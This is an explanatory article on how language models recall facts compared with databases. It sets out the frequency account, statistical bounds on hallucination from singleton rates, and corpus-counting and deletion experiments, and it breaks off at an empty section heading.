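# Why language models do not retrieve facts the way databases do, and how far the frequency of statements in training text explains their correct answers

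## How a language model answers a factual question, and how a database does

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to look up dates, capitals and who wrote a particular book. The models often give the right answer without consulting any document. They generate it by the same process as the rest of their text, whereas a database finds a record that somebody entered.

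One explanation of why language models often answer factual questions correctly is the frequency account, according to which a model's answers are right to the extent that correct statements of the fact are common in its training text. The account concerns closed-book questions, which a model must answer without search or supplied documents. For example, a model might be asked where the poet Dante Alighieri was born. He was born in Florence in 1265, according to the University of Leeds' *Introducing Dante*.

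### The query in a database

A relational database, the commonest kind, keeps facts in tables. Each row is one record and each column holds one attribute, so a table of people might have columns for an identifier, a name, a birthplace and a year of birth. The identifier is the key: no two rows share a value in that column. Names make poor keys, because Dante Alighieri was not the only Dante. Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers edit, has the key Q1067 for the poet, and other catalogues can point to him by it, as KNOT's *Dante Alighieri*, an entry in a catalogue of research projects, does. (Wikidata keeps its facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as Dante, born in, Florence, but the key does the same job.)

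A query for Dante's birthplace specifies his key, Q1067, and the birthplace column. The software finds the row with exactly that key and returns the contents of the birthplace cell. How often people have written about Dante makes no difference. A notary mentioned in only one line of a parish register is just as easy to find if someone has added him to the database.

If no row has the key, the query returns an empty result, which is easy to distinguish from the name of a city. To correct an error, an editor changes one cell, and every later query returns the new value. The record can also include a reference to the document it came from. The stored value can still be wrong. If a clerk typed "Rome" by mistake, the database returns "Rome" until an editor corrects it.

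### The query in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What it has learned sits in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, of which large models have billions. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, describe the steps. The input is a text such as "Dante was born in". From it the network computes a score *u* for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

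p(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

The program then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It adds the token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. The program answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and a cue that an answer comes next, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability. Once "Charles" is in the text, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

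No step in this procedure searches for Dante's row, although researchers have found components inside networks that work somewhat like a lookup. The procedure also has no equivalent of an empty result, because softmax gives every token some probability and the computation always has an output. An abstention such as "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, which appears only if training has made it probable at that point.

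Training starts with pretraining on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the cross-entropy loss measures how badly it did:

loss = −log p(the token that actually comes next)

The loss is 0 when the model gives a probability of 1 to the token that comes next in the training text, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Training repeatedly adjusts all the parameters to lower the average loss. This produces a base model, which developers then turn into an assistant through post-training. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and preference alignment, which pushes it towards the kind of response that people marked as better.

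In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text, whether or not the text is true. Jurafsky and Martin point out that nothing in this training enforces truth. Hallucinations, which are plausible false statements, are a predictable result. Post-training can change how readily a model declines to answer.

### A corpus of one hundred sentences

Suppose a corpus contains the words "Dante was born in" 100 times, followed 90 times by "Florence" and 10 times by "Rome", and treat each city as one token. If the model gives Florence the probability *q* and Rome the remainder, the average loss is

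L(q) = −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.325 there, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.470 at q = 0.99, where each of the ten sentences with "Rome" adds a large loss. A model therefore reaches its lowest training loss by reproducing the proportions in the text.

Greedy decoding from these probabilities gives Florence every time, while sampling gives Rome one time in ten. Swapping the counts would make greedy decoding give Rome every time, without changing the loss.

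The optimal probabilities depend on the ratio of the counts, not their size. They are the same for nine sentences against one as for 900 against 100. A single true sentence with no rival would get a probability of 1, so a model that was only a table of counts would reproduce that fact as reliably as one stated a million times. If real models have more trouble with rare facts, the reason must be some difference between them and such a table.

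A language model has no separate entry for each opening phrase. It uses the same parameters for every sentence, so training on "the Florentine poet Dante" can shift the probabilities after "Dante was born in", and so can training on sentences about other Italian poets. As a result, a model can answer a question whose wording never occurred in its training text. It can also give a birthplace for an obscure composer based on training sentences about other people with Italian names.

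A network's capacity also limits how many facts it can store, and when it cannot fit everything, it makes the most errors on rare items. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) trained networks to memorise statements generated from Wikidata. A network of 125 million parameters held 1 million facts with 95 percent accuracy, but 5 million with 79 percent. In one of their set-ups, most of the errors involved entities that appeared in very few statements (the median was 3), while most of the correct answers involved entities that appeared more than 100 times.

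Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, directly measured how far models depart from the frequencies in their training text. The text held 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once with an error, so a model that merely reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution exactly half of the total probability it gave to the solutions compared. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0 percent. The smallest network, with 3.5 million parameters, gave it 18.6 percent, partly because it also gave probability to wrong solutions that were not in the training text. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, networks of every size showed no preference for the truth in the main experiments. The gain over one half may not extend to facts such as birthplaces, because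 a network can in principle work out the answer to a mathematical problem but cannot infer from Dante's name that he was born in Florence.

Style also has an influence. *Formality is Favored* (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on biographies that contradict one another and checked which version became more probable. Krestnikov summarizes the result as a preference for formal text of good surface quality.

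### Where the comparison came from

*A Neural Knowledge Language Model* (2016) argued that a larger corpus and a bigger model would hardly be enough for a plain language model to hold many facts, and proposed joining the network to a store of facts. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested models that had not been trained for this purpose. Their test, LAMA, turns facts, such as Dante's birthplace, into sentences with a missing word and measures how often a model ranks the right word first.

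The best model was Google's BERT-large, which fills gaps using the words on both sides. It got 16.1 percent of birthplaces right and 32.3 percent of a wider set of facts covering 41 relations. On the wider set, a conventional fact-extraction system that was given the relevant sentences scored 33.8 percent. BERT-large's results varied greatly by type of fact. It scored 74.5 percent where each subject has one answer and each answer one subject, as with capitals, and 24.3 percent where a subject can have many answers and an answer many subjects. Petroni and colleagues warned that the model might have learned which names occur together without learning what the sentences state. That warning still holds, but BERT-large is tiny by current standards, and its scores don't show what today's models can recall.

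Heinzerling and Inui gave a conditional yes to the question in Petroni's title. A model has to store many facts about many entities, which their networks did once they had an added component for representing entities. It also has to return a fact when the query is worded differently from the statement it memorised. To test this, they trained RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, on 100,000 birthplaces and 100,000 places of death. The places of death were a control, included so that a model that simply linked each person to one city would fail. Accuracy was 98 percent on the memorised wording, 32 percent when the query took the form of a question, and 20 percent when "is from" replaced "was born in". With some rewordings it fell as low as 3 percent. Further training on examples of a new wording, from a handful to several hundred, restored most of the lost accuracy in the pretrained model. Databases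 are no more flexible, as Petroni and colleagues had observed, because a query that uses the wrong identifier for a relation returns nothing.

Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, thought that models could not replace knowledge bases, and listed the reasons with examples from GPT-3, then among the largest models:

- GPT-3 had no entry for Alan Turing's birthplace. It gave "London" a probability of 83 percent.
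- Turing never married, and Wikidata has an explicit "no value" for his spouse. GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing married" with an invented name.
- GPT-3 placed Turing's death in Warrington instead of Wilmslow. An editor has no cell to correct, and the output comes with no source to check.

They also credited the models with breadth. GPT-3 could name several of Turing's colleagues, a relation that the major knowledge bases did not include.

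Razniewski and colleagues held that nobody can enumerate what a model has stored. Strictly, that is still true, but repeated prompting can now list many of its facts. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes a program that asks a model for facts about one entity, then about every entity named in the replies, and so on. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, used this method to extract 100 million triples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for $14,000. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, built a cleaner collection of 38.4 million, and human checkers found 94.5 percent of a sample of 200 to be true. That figure covers only facts that the model itself produced, and questions that somebody else picks can be harder.

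The difference in how models and databases handle wording has held up better. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model kept its facts in one common store, a fact it could produce in one format should also be available in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9 percent of the testable cases, the fact was not available in the other format by the expected point in training.

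Many assistants can now search the web or query a database before they answer, which adds a database-like part to the system. Razniewski and colleagues had already described such combinations as promising. On the GPTKB 2.0 website, for example, when a user asks what Budapest is known for, an agent finds the key for Budapest and the relation "notable for", writes a formal query, runs it and reports the result. The model still has to choose the right record and phrase the answer, but the fact comes from a stored entry that the user can inspect. The frequency account concerns answers that a model gives without such a lookup.

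### What "frequency" can mean

Researchers use the word for at least four different quantities, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

| Quantity | In Dante's case | Its weakness as a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the subject | Documents that mention Dante | Most have nothing about his birth |
| Co-occurrence count | Documents that contain both "Dante" and "Florence" | Many concern his political career there |
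| Fact count | Documents that state that he was born in Florence | Wording varies, so a simple search misses some |
| Share of true statements | Correct statements as a fraction of all statements about his birthplace | One out of one looks the same as a thousand out of a thousand |

The frequency account concerns the fact count, which is the number of times the training text states a fact. Most studies have to estimate it from the co-occurrence count, which is how often the subject and the answer appear together, or, when only the developer can search the training text, from a popularity proxy such as Wikipedia page views. In the toy corpus, the optimum depends only on the share of statements that are true.

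Razniewski and colleagues tentatively traced the false claim that Turing died in Warrington to reports about a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near his birthplace. Such reports put "Turing" and "Warrington" in the same document without stating where he died.

The frequency account has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form holds that, other things being equal, accuracy rises with the number of times a fact appears in the training text. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) is typical in treating frequency in the training data as one important influence on whether a model acquires and recalls a fact. The weak form fits well with the limits on model capacity, and theorists have derived a minimum error rate for base models from the share of facts that appear only once in training.

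The strong form of the claim is that frequency alone determines how likely a model is to answer correctly. Two facts that appear equally often in the training text would then have the same chance of a correct answer, whatever the model, the question or the kind of fact. Heinzerling and Inui's rewording experiment is strong evidence against this. With the same facts and the same training, accuracy ranged from 98 percent down to 3 percent depending on how the query was phrased. A defender could make the weaker claim that frequency determines what a model stores and phrasing affects only what it outputs, but that would need its own evidence.

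### Learning from repetition and guessing from it

Even the weak form covers two very different processes. One is the exposure effect, in which a model is more likely to learn a fact the more often its training text states it. The other is base-rate guessing, in which the model has not learned the fact but gives an answer that is common for questions of that kind, and is sometimes right.

One of Petroni and colleagues' examples shows how hard it can be to tell a recalled fact from a plausible guess. The composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. When BERT-large completed a sentence about his birthplace, it gave "Rome" and "Florence" nearly equal probabilities of about 17 percent, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. This looks like a list of large Italian cities that would fit almost any Italian name. If "Florence" had ranked slightly ahead of "Rome", the test would have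 counted the fact as known.

To check for such guessing, Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that gives every subject the most common answer for that relation in the test. It scored 22.0 percent on the wider set of facts, against 32.3 for BERT-large. On birthplaces it scored 4.6 percent against 16.1, so the person's name was helping BERT-large there, though not necessarily because the model had knowledge of the person. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) cites a finding that part of the models' success came from names that make the answer easy to guess. Petroni and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the number of times the answer occurred in the training text, but not with the number of times the subject did. Guessing would produce that pattern, whereas an exposure effect should also favour well-known subjects.

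In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second set of questions with the same 41 relations but spread the answers evenly, so that no single city or language was often correct. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4 to 16.5 percent. Its five most frequent predictions for each relation still made up 52 percent of its answers, although the five most frequent true answers covered under 8 percent of the questions. When the researchers removed the subject and left only "was born in" with a gap on either side, the predictions still resembled those for the full sentences in more than half of the relations. They called the process "guided guessing", in which the phrasing sets the range of answers and the subject influences the choice among them.

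This result is about BERT-large, and larger models may guess less. But in a model of any size, accuracy could climb with frequency whether the model is guessing a typical answer or has learned about the subject. Subjects whose true answer is unusual for its kind help distinguish the two. Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, which few people would name as the birthplace of a German physicist picked at random, so a model that answers "Ulm" has learned something about Einstein.

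## What statistical theory predicts about rare facts

Einstein's birthday is harder to guess than his birthplace. A model whose only information about him is that he was a German physicist could narrow his birthplace down to a list of cities, but his birthday could be any of 365 dates, ignoring 29 February, all about equally likely. Guessing therefore gets about one birthday in 365 right, so a model that often gives correct birthdays must have learned them from text that states them.

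Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts arbitrary when no rule or pattern in the training text settles whether an unseen one is true. Their main example is who ate what for lunch, and where, when and why. Systematic facts follow from rules, so a model that has learned how numbers work can judge correctly that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has ever written that down. Birthplaces fall in between, since a person's name is some evidence of where they were born. The theory in this section concerns arbitrary facts, and its central quantity is the share of facts that appear only once in the training text.

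### Estimating what a sample has missed

A training text is a sample of what people write, and it lacks some facts that they mention only occasionally. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the next statement from the same source contains a fact absent from the sample. In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate it from the sample alone, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. This Good-Turing estimate equals the share of statements in the sample whose fact appears there exactly once.

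Suppose a sample holds ten statements of birthdays: four of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's and one each for three other people. Three of the ten statements give a birthday that occurs only once, so the next statement has an estimated 30 percent chance of giving a birthday that is not in the sample. This estimate works because the draws are independent, so each of the ten statements was equally likely to come last. A statement in last place would have been new only if none of the other nine gave the same birthday, which is true of three of the ten. That share estimates the chance that the next statement will give a new birthday.

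With ten items this estimate is very rough, but its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the sample size. A sample of a million gives an estimate within 0.006 of the true value with 99 percent probability, according to a guarantee that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier statistical work.

Larger corpora do not necessarily eliminate the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections that follow a power law, a constant fraction of the items occurs exactly once, however large the collection grows. They suggest that minutes of public meetings, for example, may contain many unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else on the web.

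### Why a calibrated model makes errors

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to generated text. In their sense, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with about the same probability have, on average, that probability in the source of the training text. They apply the test to pieces of information rather than tokens because old trigram models, which choose each word from the previous two, had calibrated token probabilities but produced mostly gibberish.

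Calibration is a weak requirement, because a forecaster can meet it by giving the annual average chance of rain every day, which doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a calibrated model can give each date a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are reasonable given the text, but a date drawn from them is wrong 364 times out of 365.

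Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The argument starts from the Good-Turing estimate, by which the missing mass is close to the share of facts seen once. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in the source. It has no basis for picking out the true ones, and false ones vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

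The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text has no errors, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It also assumes that the model generates text without any question to answer.

### From generating answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues added questions and abstentions, and derived the bound differently, by comparing answer generation with a task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier decides whether a response to a question is valid. Half of the test items are valid examples from the training distribution, and the other half pair a question with a randomly chosen wrong answer.

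Any language model can do this task. Let E_c be the set of wrong answers to a question c, and let min|E_c| be the size of the smallest such set, which is 364 for birthdays. The classifier accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c|, and rejects it otherwise. Theorem 1 of the paper is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Here err is the model's rate of wrong responses, err_iiv is the classifier's rate of mistakes, V_c is the set of valid responses to c, and δ is a calibration error defined below.

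The factor of 2 comes from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a wrong date, the model gives that date a probability above 1/364, while the date makes up only 1/728 of the test items for that question, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If it rejects correct dates, the training text contains responses that the model considers improbable. A calibrated model must generate such low-probability responses about as often as they occur in the text. Only a couple of them per question can be valid, each with a probability of at most 1/364, so almost all of those it generates are errors.

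For arbitrary facts, the classifier's mistakes are easy to count. In the model that Kalai and colleagues analyse, each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others. If a question never appeared with its answer, nothing in training could depend on that answer, so one can imagine picking it after training has finished. Whichever dates the classifier accepts, it is then wrong half the time on average. Twice one half is 1, so the whole of the missing mass counts towards err. This leads to Theorem 2:

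err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- **err** is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, when each question comes up as often as it does in the training distribution.
- **sr** is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. Examples with the response "I don't know" do not count as answers.
- **N** is the number of training examples, each a question with a response, and ln is the natural logarithm.
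- **min|E_c|** is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 above it counts the valid responses, which are the correct answer and "I don't know".
- **δ** concerns the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/min|E_c|. It is the difference, ignoring the sign, between their total probability in the model's output and their total probability in the training distribution.

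The bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, for any learning algorithm and any network design.

### The bound in numbers

If one fifth of the training examples are singletons (sr = 0.2) and every question has 364 wrong answers, the size of the training set makes a large difference. The last column shows the same theorem's upper limit on the errors of one particular calibrated algorithm.

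| N | 2/364 | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on err | Upper limit for the best-case algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.329 | none (below zero) | 0.241 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ | 0.212 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ | 0.201 |

The guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8 percent, less δ, with a million examples, and rises to about 18 percent, less δ, with a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, base models should get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. That 20 percent minimum is the limit for a calibrated model when N is very large.

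The summary also leaves out that its percentages are shares of statements and responses, not of people. In the sample of ten statements above, the singleton rate is 3 out of 10, although 3 of the 5 different birthdays occur only once. The error rate likewise gives more weight to common questions. An error rate of 0.2 means that one response in five is wrong, but the wrong ones may involve far more than a fifth of all people.

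### Why training keeps the calibration error small

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues show that minimising the cross-entropy loss tends to make it small. They multiply the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that all probabilities again add up to 1. At s = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, some other value of s gives a lower loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

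For example, suppose a model that generates statements without being asked questions assigns a total probability of 0.7 to its high-probability statements, but they make up only 0.6 of the training distribution. Then δ is 0.1. Multiplying the model's probabilities for those statements by about 0.64, then rescaling all its probabilities to sum to 1, brings the total down to 0.6 and lowers the average loss by about 0.023. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment will tend to learn it during training.

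*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the reasoning from individual strings to meanings. If a model puts 70 percent of its probability on one answer, counting all its wordings, and that answer is right less than 70 percent of the time, lowering the probability of all those wordings would reduce the loss. The paper conjectures that base models make such easy reductions. To do so, the network needs some internal signal, before it generates the answer, of how confident it will be. Where it lacks that signal, the conjecture allows for poor calibration.

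The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the kind in their theorem. However, δ compares totals at a single threshold, so it can be small even in a model that is poorly calibrated elsewhere.

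### Facts seen once and facts never seen

The unavoidable errors in Theorem 2 are on questions that the training text never answered. The proof uses singletons only to estimate how often such questions come up, so it does not show that models get singletons wrong.

The algorithm behind the table's last column memorises every answer in the training text, so it never gives a wrong date for a question that appeared with its answer even once. If the training text lacks the answer, the algorithm abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a date at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is close to sr even though it makes no errors on the singletons.

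The theory therefore predicts that accuracy will jump when a fact's count in the training text goes from zero to one, and that further repetitions will add nothing. If a study measures a fact's popularity instead of counting its appearances, however, even the memorising algorithm would show accuracy rising smoothly. A fact that appears once on average in training texts of a given size has a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all in any one of them. At an average of three the chance is 5 percent, and at five it is 0.7 percent, so the algorithm's accuracy would rise from about 63 percent at an average of one to over 99 percent at five, and then level off. Missing facts could fully explain a rise in accuracy with a popularity proxy, but not a rise between ten actual appearances and a thousand.

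Kalai and Vempala likewise see no statistical reason for a model to make up references, a common complaint about chatbots. Most published articles appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' CVs, so the missing mass should be low. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since the model's parameters also have to encode many other kinds of information.

Theorem 1 is compatible with this explanation. If a network is too small to represent all the answers in its training text, even the best classifier built on that network design makes some mistakes, and err must be at least about twice that classifier's error rate. But the theorem does not determine which facts are lost. The finding that errors fall mostly on rare facts comes from experiments such as Heinzerling and Inui's, and researchers have since measured capacity in bits. Also, unlike the memorising algorithm,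 gradient training changes the parameters in small steps, so seeing a fact once may not be enough for the model to learn it.

The theorem makes several other simplifying assumptions:

- The training text is free of errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real text to make matters worse, because models can also reproduce the mistakes in it.
- There is only one way to write each fact. With several wordings, they again expect more errors.
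- Test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Users may well ask about obscure people more often than the web does.

The result also concerns base models, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because such a system is badly calibrated. If nine in ten responses in the training distribution are answers, a model that always abstains has a δ of 0.9, which cancels the bound. Post-training can therefore reduce these errors by moving a model away from the training distribution, although scoring rules that reward guessing encourage them.

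### When unseen facts are partly predictable

Few facts are as arbitrary as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala note that a model may hallucinate less about what people ate for lunch if many people eat the same lunch every day. The model can then produce true statements that were never in the training text.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the theory's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and add a "frontier" of plausible ones. If each of these has an even chance of being true, the model should produce on average one correct new statement for every false one from the frontier. A higher share of facts that appear only once in the training text then goes with more correct new statements and more false ones.

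The researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. The models recovered more of the held-back targets as the share of rare training examples rose from 0 to 100 percent. When they trained gpt-oss-20b on the same materials data for three or five rounds instead of one, its calibration error grew with the share of rare examples, and it no longer recovered more targets as that share rose.

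This is less direct evidence about facts than the theorem might suggest. In the chemistry task, an example counted as rare if its combination of elements appeared only once, which is not a count of how often a single fact was repeated. But the result does show that a model can be right about something with a fact count of zero, which could happen only by luck if facts were purely arbitrary, as the theory assumes.

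### Experiments that control repetition

Researchers can set the singleton rate of an artificial corpus, though not that of the web. Miao and Kearns (2025; final version February 2026) did this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by drawing training facts from Pareto distributions, in which a few facts recur many times and most are rare. A single parameter controls how uneven the repetition is.

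The simplest models tested were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six entries from the film database IMDb: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model trained on 10,000 such lists and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the share of facts that appeared once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent.

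A perfectly calibrated model would have hallucinated almost all the time at the top end. The lower figure is consistent with the bound because the models' miscalibration also rose. Part of the increase is probably because a bigram model uses only the previous entry, so after "drama" it can produce the year of any drama in the training text. Models that use more of the previous entries do better. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that models using three or more previous entries on similar lists of biographical facts rarely produced a list that was not in the training text.

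Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on invented biographies. The models, two sizes each of Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, were small by current standards. Those trained on datasets with fewer singletons hallucinated less and learned faster. This agrees with the theory, but the improvement could come from fewer missing facts or from more exposure to other facts, because datasets with fewer singletons also repeat other facts more often.

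They then tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately making the models miscalibrated, without changing the original mix of facts. In one run, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times each in the last third of training. This reduced T5-Small's hallucination rate by roughly 40 percent on a dataset where 27.65 percent of facts appeared once. Accuracy on direct prompts, such as completing a sentence about someone's birthday, stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have continued to improve it. Other settings reduced hallucination by up to 62 percent, using 2.5 times the baseline computation.

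The GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, hallucinated more when the repetition came late in training. Repetition at the start reduced hallucination by only 8 to 10 percent. The 40 percent figure therefore describes one small model and may not apply to other designs.

Miao and Kearns attribute the improvement to a shift of probability towards statements that the model has already learned well. If so, the model generates fewer false biographies without having learned more people's birthdays. They warn that such a model may produce the repeated facts too often.

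### Probability outside the training text

That explanation fits a result that Das and Srivastava proved in May 2026. They define innovation as the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Since the theory assumes error-free training text, any probability given to falsehoods counts as innovation. They also proved that, conversely, if true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates at all almost certainly gives some probability to falsehoods.

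They also bounded the amount. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − 100K/|U|)

If there are a million unseen statements for every possible truth, at least 99.99 percent of what the model innovates is false.

According to the newer result, miscalibration reduces hallucination only if the model gives less probability to statements it has not seen. A miscalibrated model that still innovates hallucinates at nearly the same rate as it innovates. This condition is not apparent from Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which simply subtracts miscalibration from the bound.

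One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds becomes uninformative as the training text grows, unless they add an assumption about how probability is spread over the unseen statements. Das and Srivastava's result needs no such assumption, so more text does not remove the problem as long as the model continues to innovate. However, their bound becomes very weak when they express it through the missing mass, which they have to divide by K + 1.

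In their main experiment, Das and Srivastava used 2,350 customer reviews to train models that use between one and six previous words as context. They then asked a person and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The rate of texts that failed this test closely followed the innovation rate. However, a text can pass the test and still be false, and a large language model constantly produces sentences that are new in wording but repeat a known fact. To try to address the second problem, Das and Srivastava also counted a text as new only if a measure of similarity in meaning placed it far enough from every training text, and the two rates still moved together.

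## Counting facts in real training text, and retraining without them

The memorising algorithm in the theory of Kalai and colleagues can learn a fact from a single occurrence. To find out whether real models can do the same, researchers have to count how often facts appear in the text the models trained on. Companies rarely publish that text, but some research groups release it with the model.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used such open corpora in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, the usual starting point for later work on the subject. One of their example questions is in what city the poet Dante was born.

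### From a question to a count

For the Dante question, the count takes four steps:

1. An entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a knowledge base, goes through the whole corpus and records which entities each document mentions.
2. The same program processes the question together with its accepted answers, which are "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy". The entity that turns up most often among the answers, Florence, becomes the answer entity.
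3. If the question names several entities, the researchers keep the one that shares the most documents with the answer entity. Here it is Dante.
4. The result is the number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The researchers dropped every question with a count of zero, because a zero probably meant that the linker had missed a name. Their data can therefore show how accuracy changes as the count rises from one, but not whether accuracy makes the jump that the theory predicts between no statements and one.

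This is a co-occurrence count, and it is well above the fact count. To check it, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA and read one of the counted documents for each. Only 33 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27 percent had some relevant information, such as the architect of the Chrysler Building when the question also concerned its height. They added the two groups together to report a precision of about 60 percent.

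### Accuracy between ten documents and ten thousand

BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of TriviaQA questions when its training text contained around 10 documents relevant to the question. It answered more than 55 percent correctly when there were around 10,000. Smaller BLOOM models and the GPT-Neo family, which ranges from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, showed the same trend on TriviaQA and on a second question set, Natural Questions.

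Missing facts probably do not explain the low end of this curve. If each of ten documents had an independent one-in-three chance of containing the answer, all ten would lack it for only about 2 percent of such questions. The memorising algorithm would get nearly all of the rest right, whereas BLOOM-176B got three quarters of them wrong. The chances are not actually independent, since some pairs of names often appear together for reasons unrelated to the question, but this would have to be true of most of the questions to explain the result.

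Accuracy depended on how often the question's entity and the answer's entity appeared together. It also rose with each entity's own count, but this correlation disappeared among pairs that shared fewer than five documents.

Questions about rare facts are not especially confusing. Kandpal and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, using questions that five people had answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. They scored each person against the other four, and people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. GPT-Neo models followed the same pattern when the prompt included the right Wikipedia paragraph. Because the people could read the answers instead of having to remember them, the comparison does not show whether rare facts are harder to memorise for some other reason, such as unusual names.

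The researchers also compared the counts from five corpora. Different groups had collected the corpora in different ways, but the rank correlations between the counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in one large collection of English text is usually rare in the others, so adding another collection would leave the same facts among the rarest.

### Deleting the documents

To test whether the documents cause the correct answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of English web pages. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents, picked 100 questions from each group and deleted every document relevant to any of them. This removed about 30 percent of C4. They trained a second model on the remaining text and compared the two.

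The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training text. The two models differed little on questions with few relevant documents, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

This is evidence that the deleted documents matter, but the experiment changed several things at once. The second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues responded by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but the overall decline affects those questions too. A third model, trained without a random 30 percent of the text, would have separated the effect of deleting those documents from the effect of training less. Deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence also removes much other information about Dante.

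The deletion also reduced each count to zero, or as close to zero as the linker allowed. The memorising algorithm would also fail after such a deletion. The retraining therefore supports a causal role for documents that mention both entities, but the evidence that a thousand such documents work better than ten still comes from the correlation.

### How far word association can go

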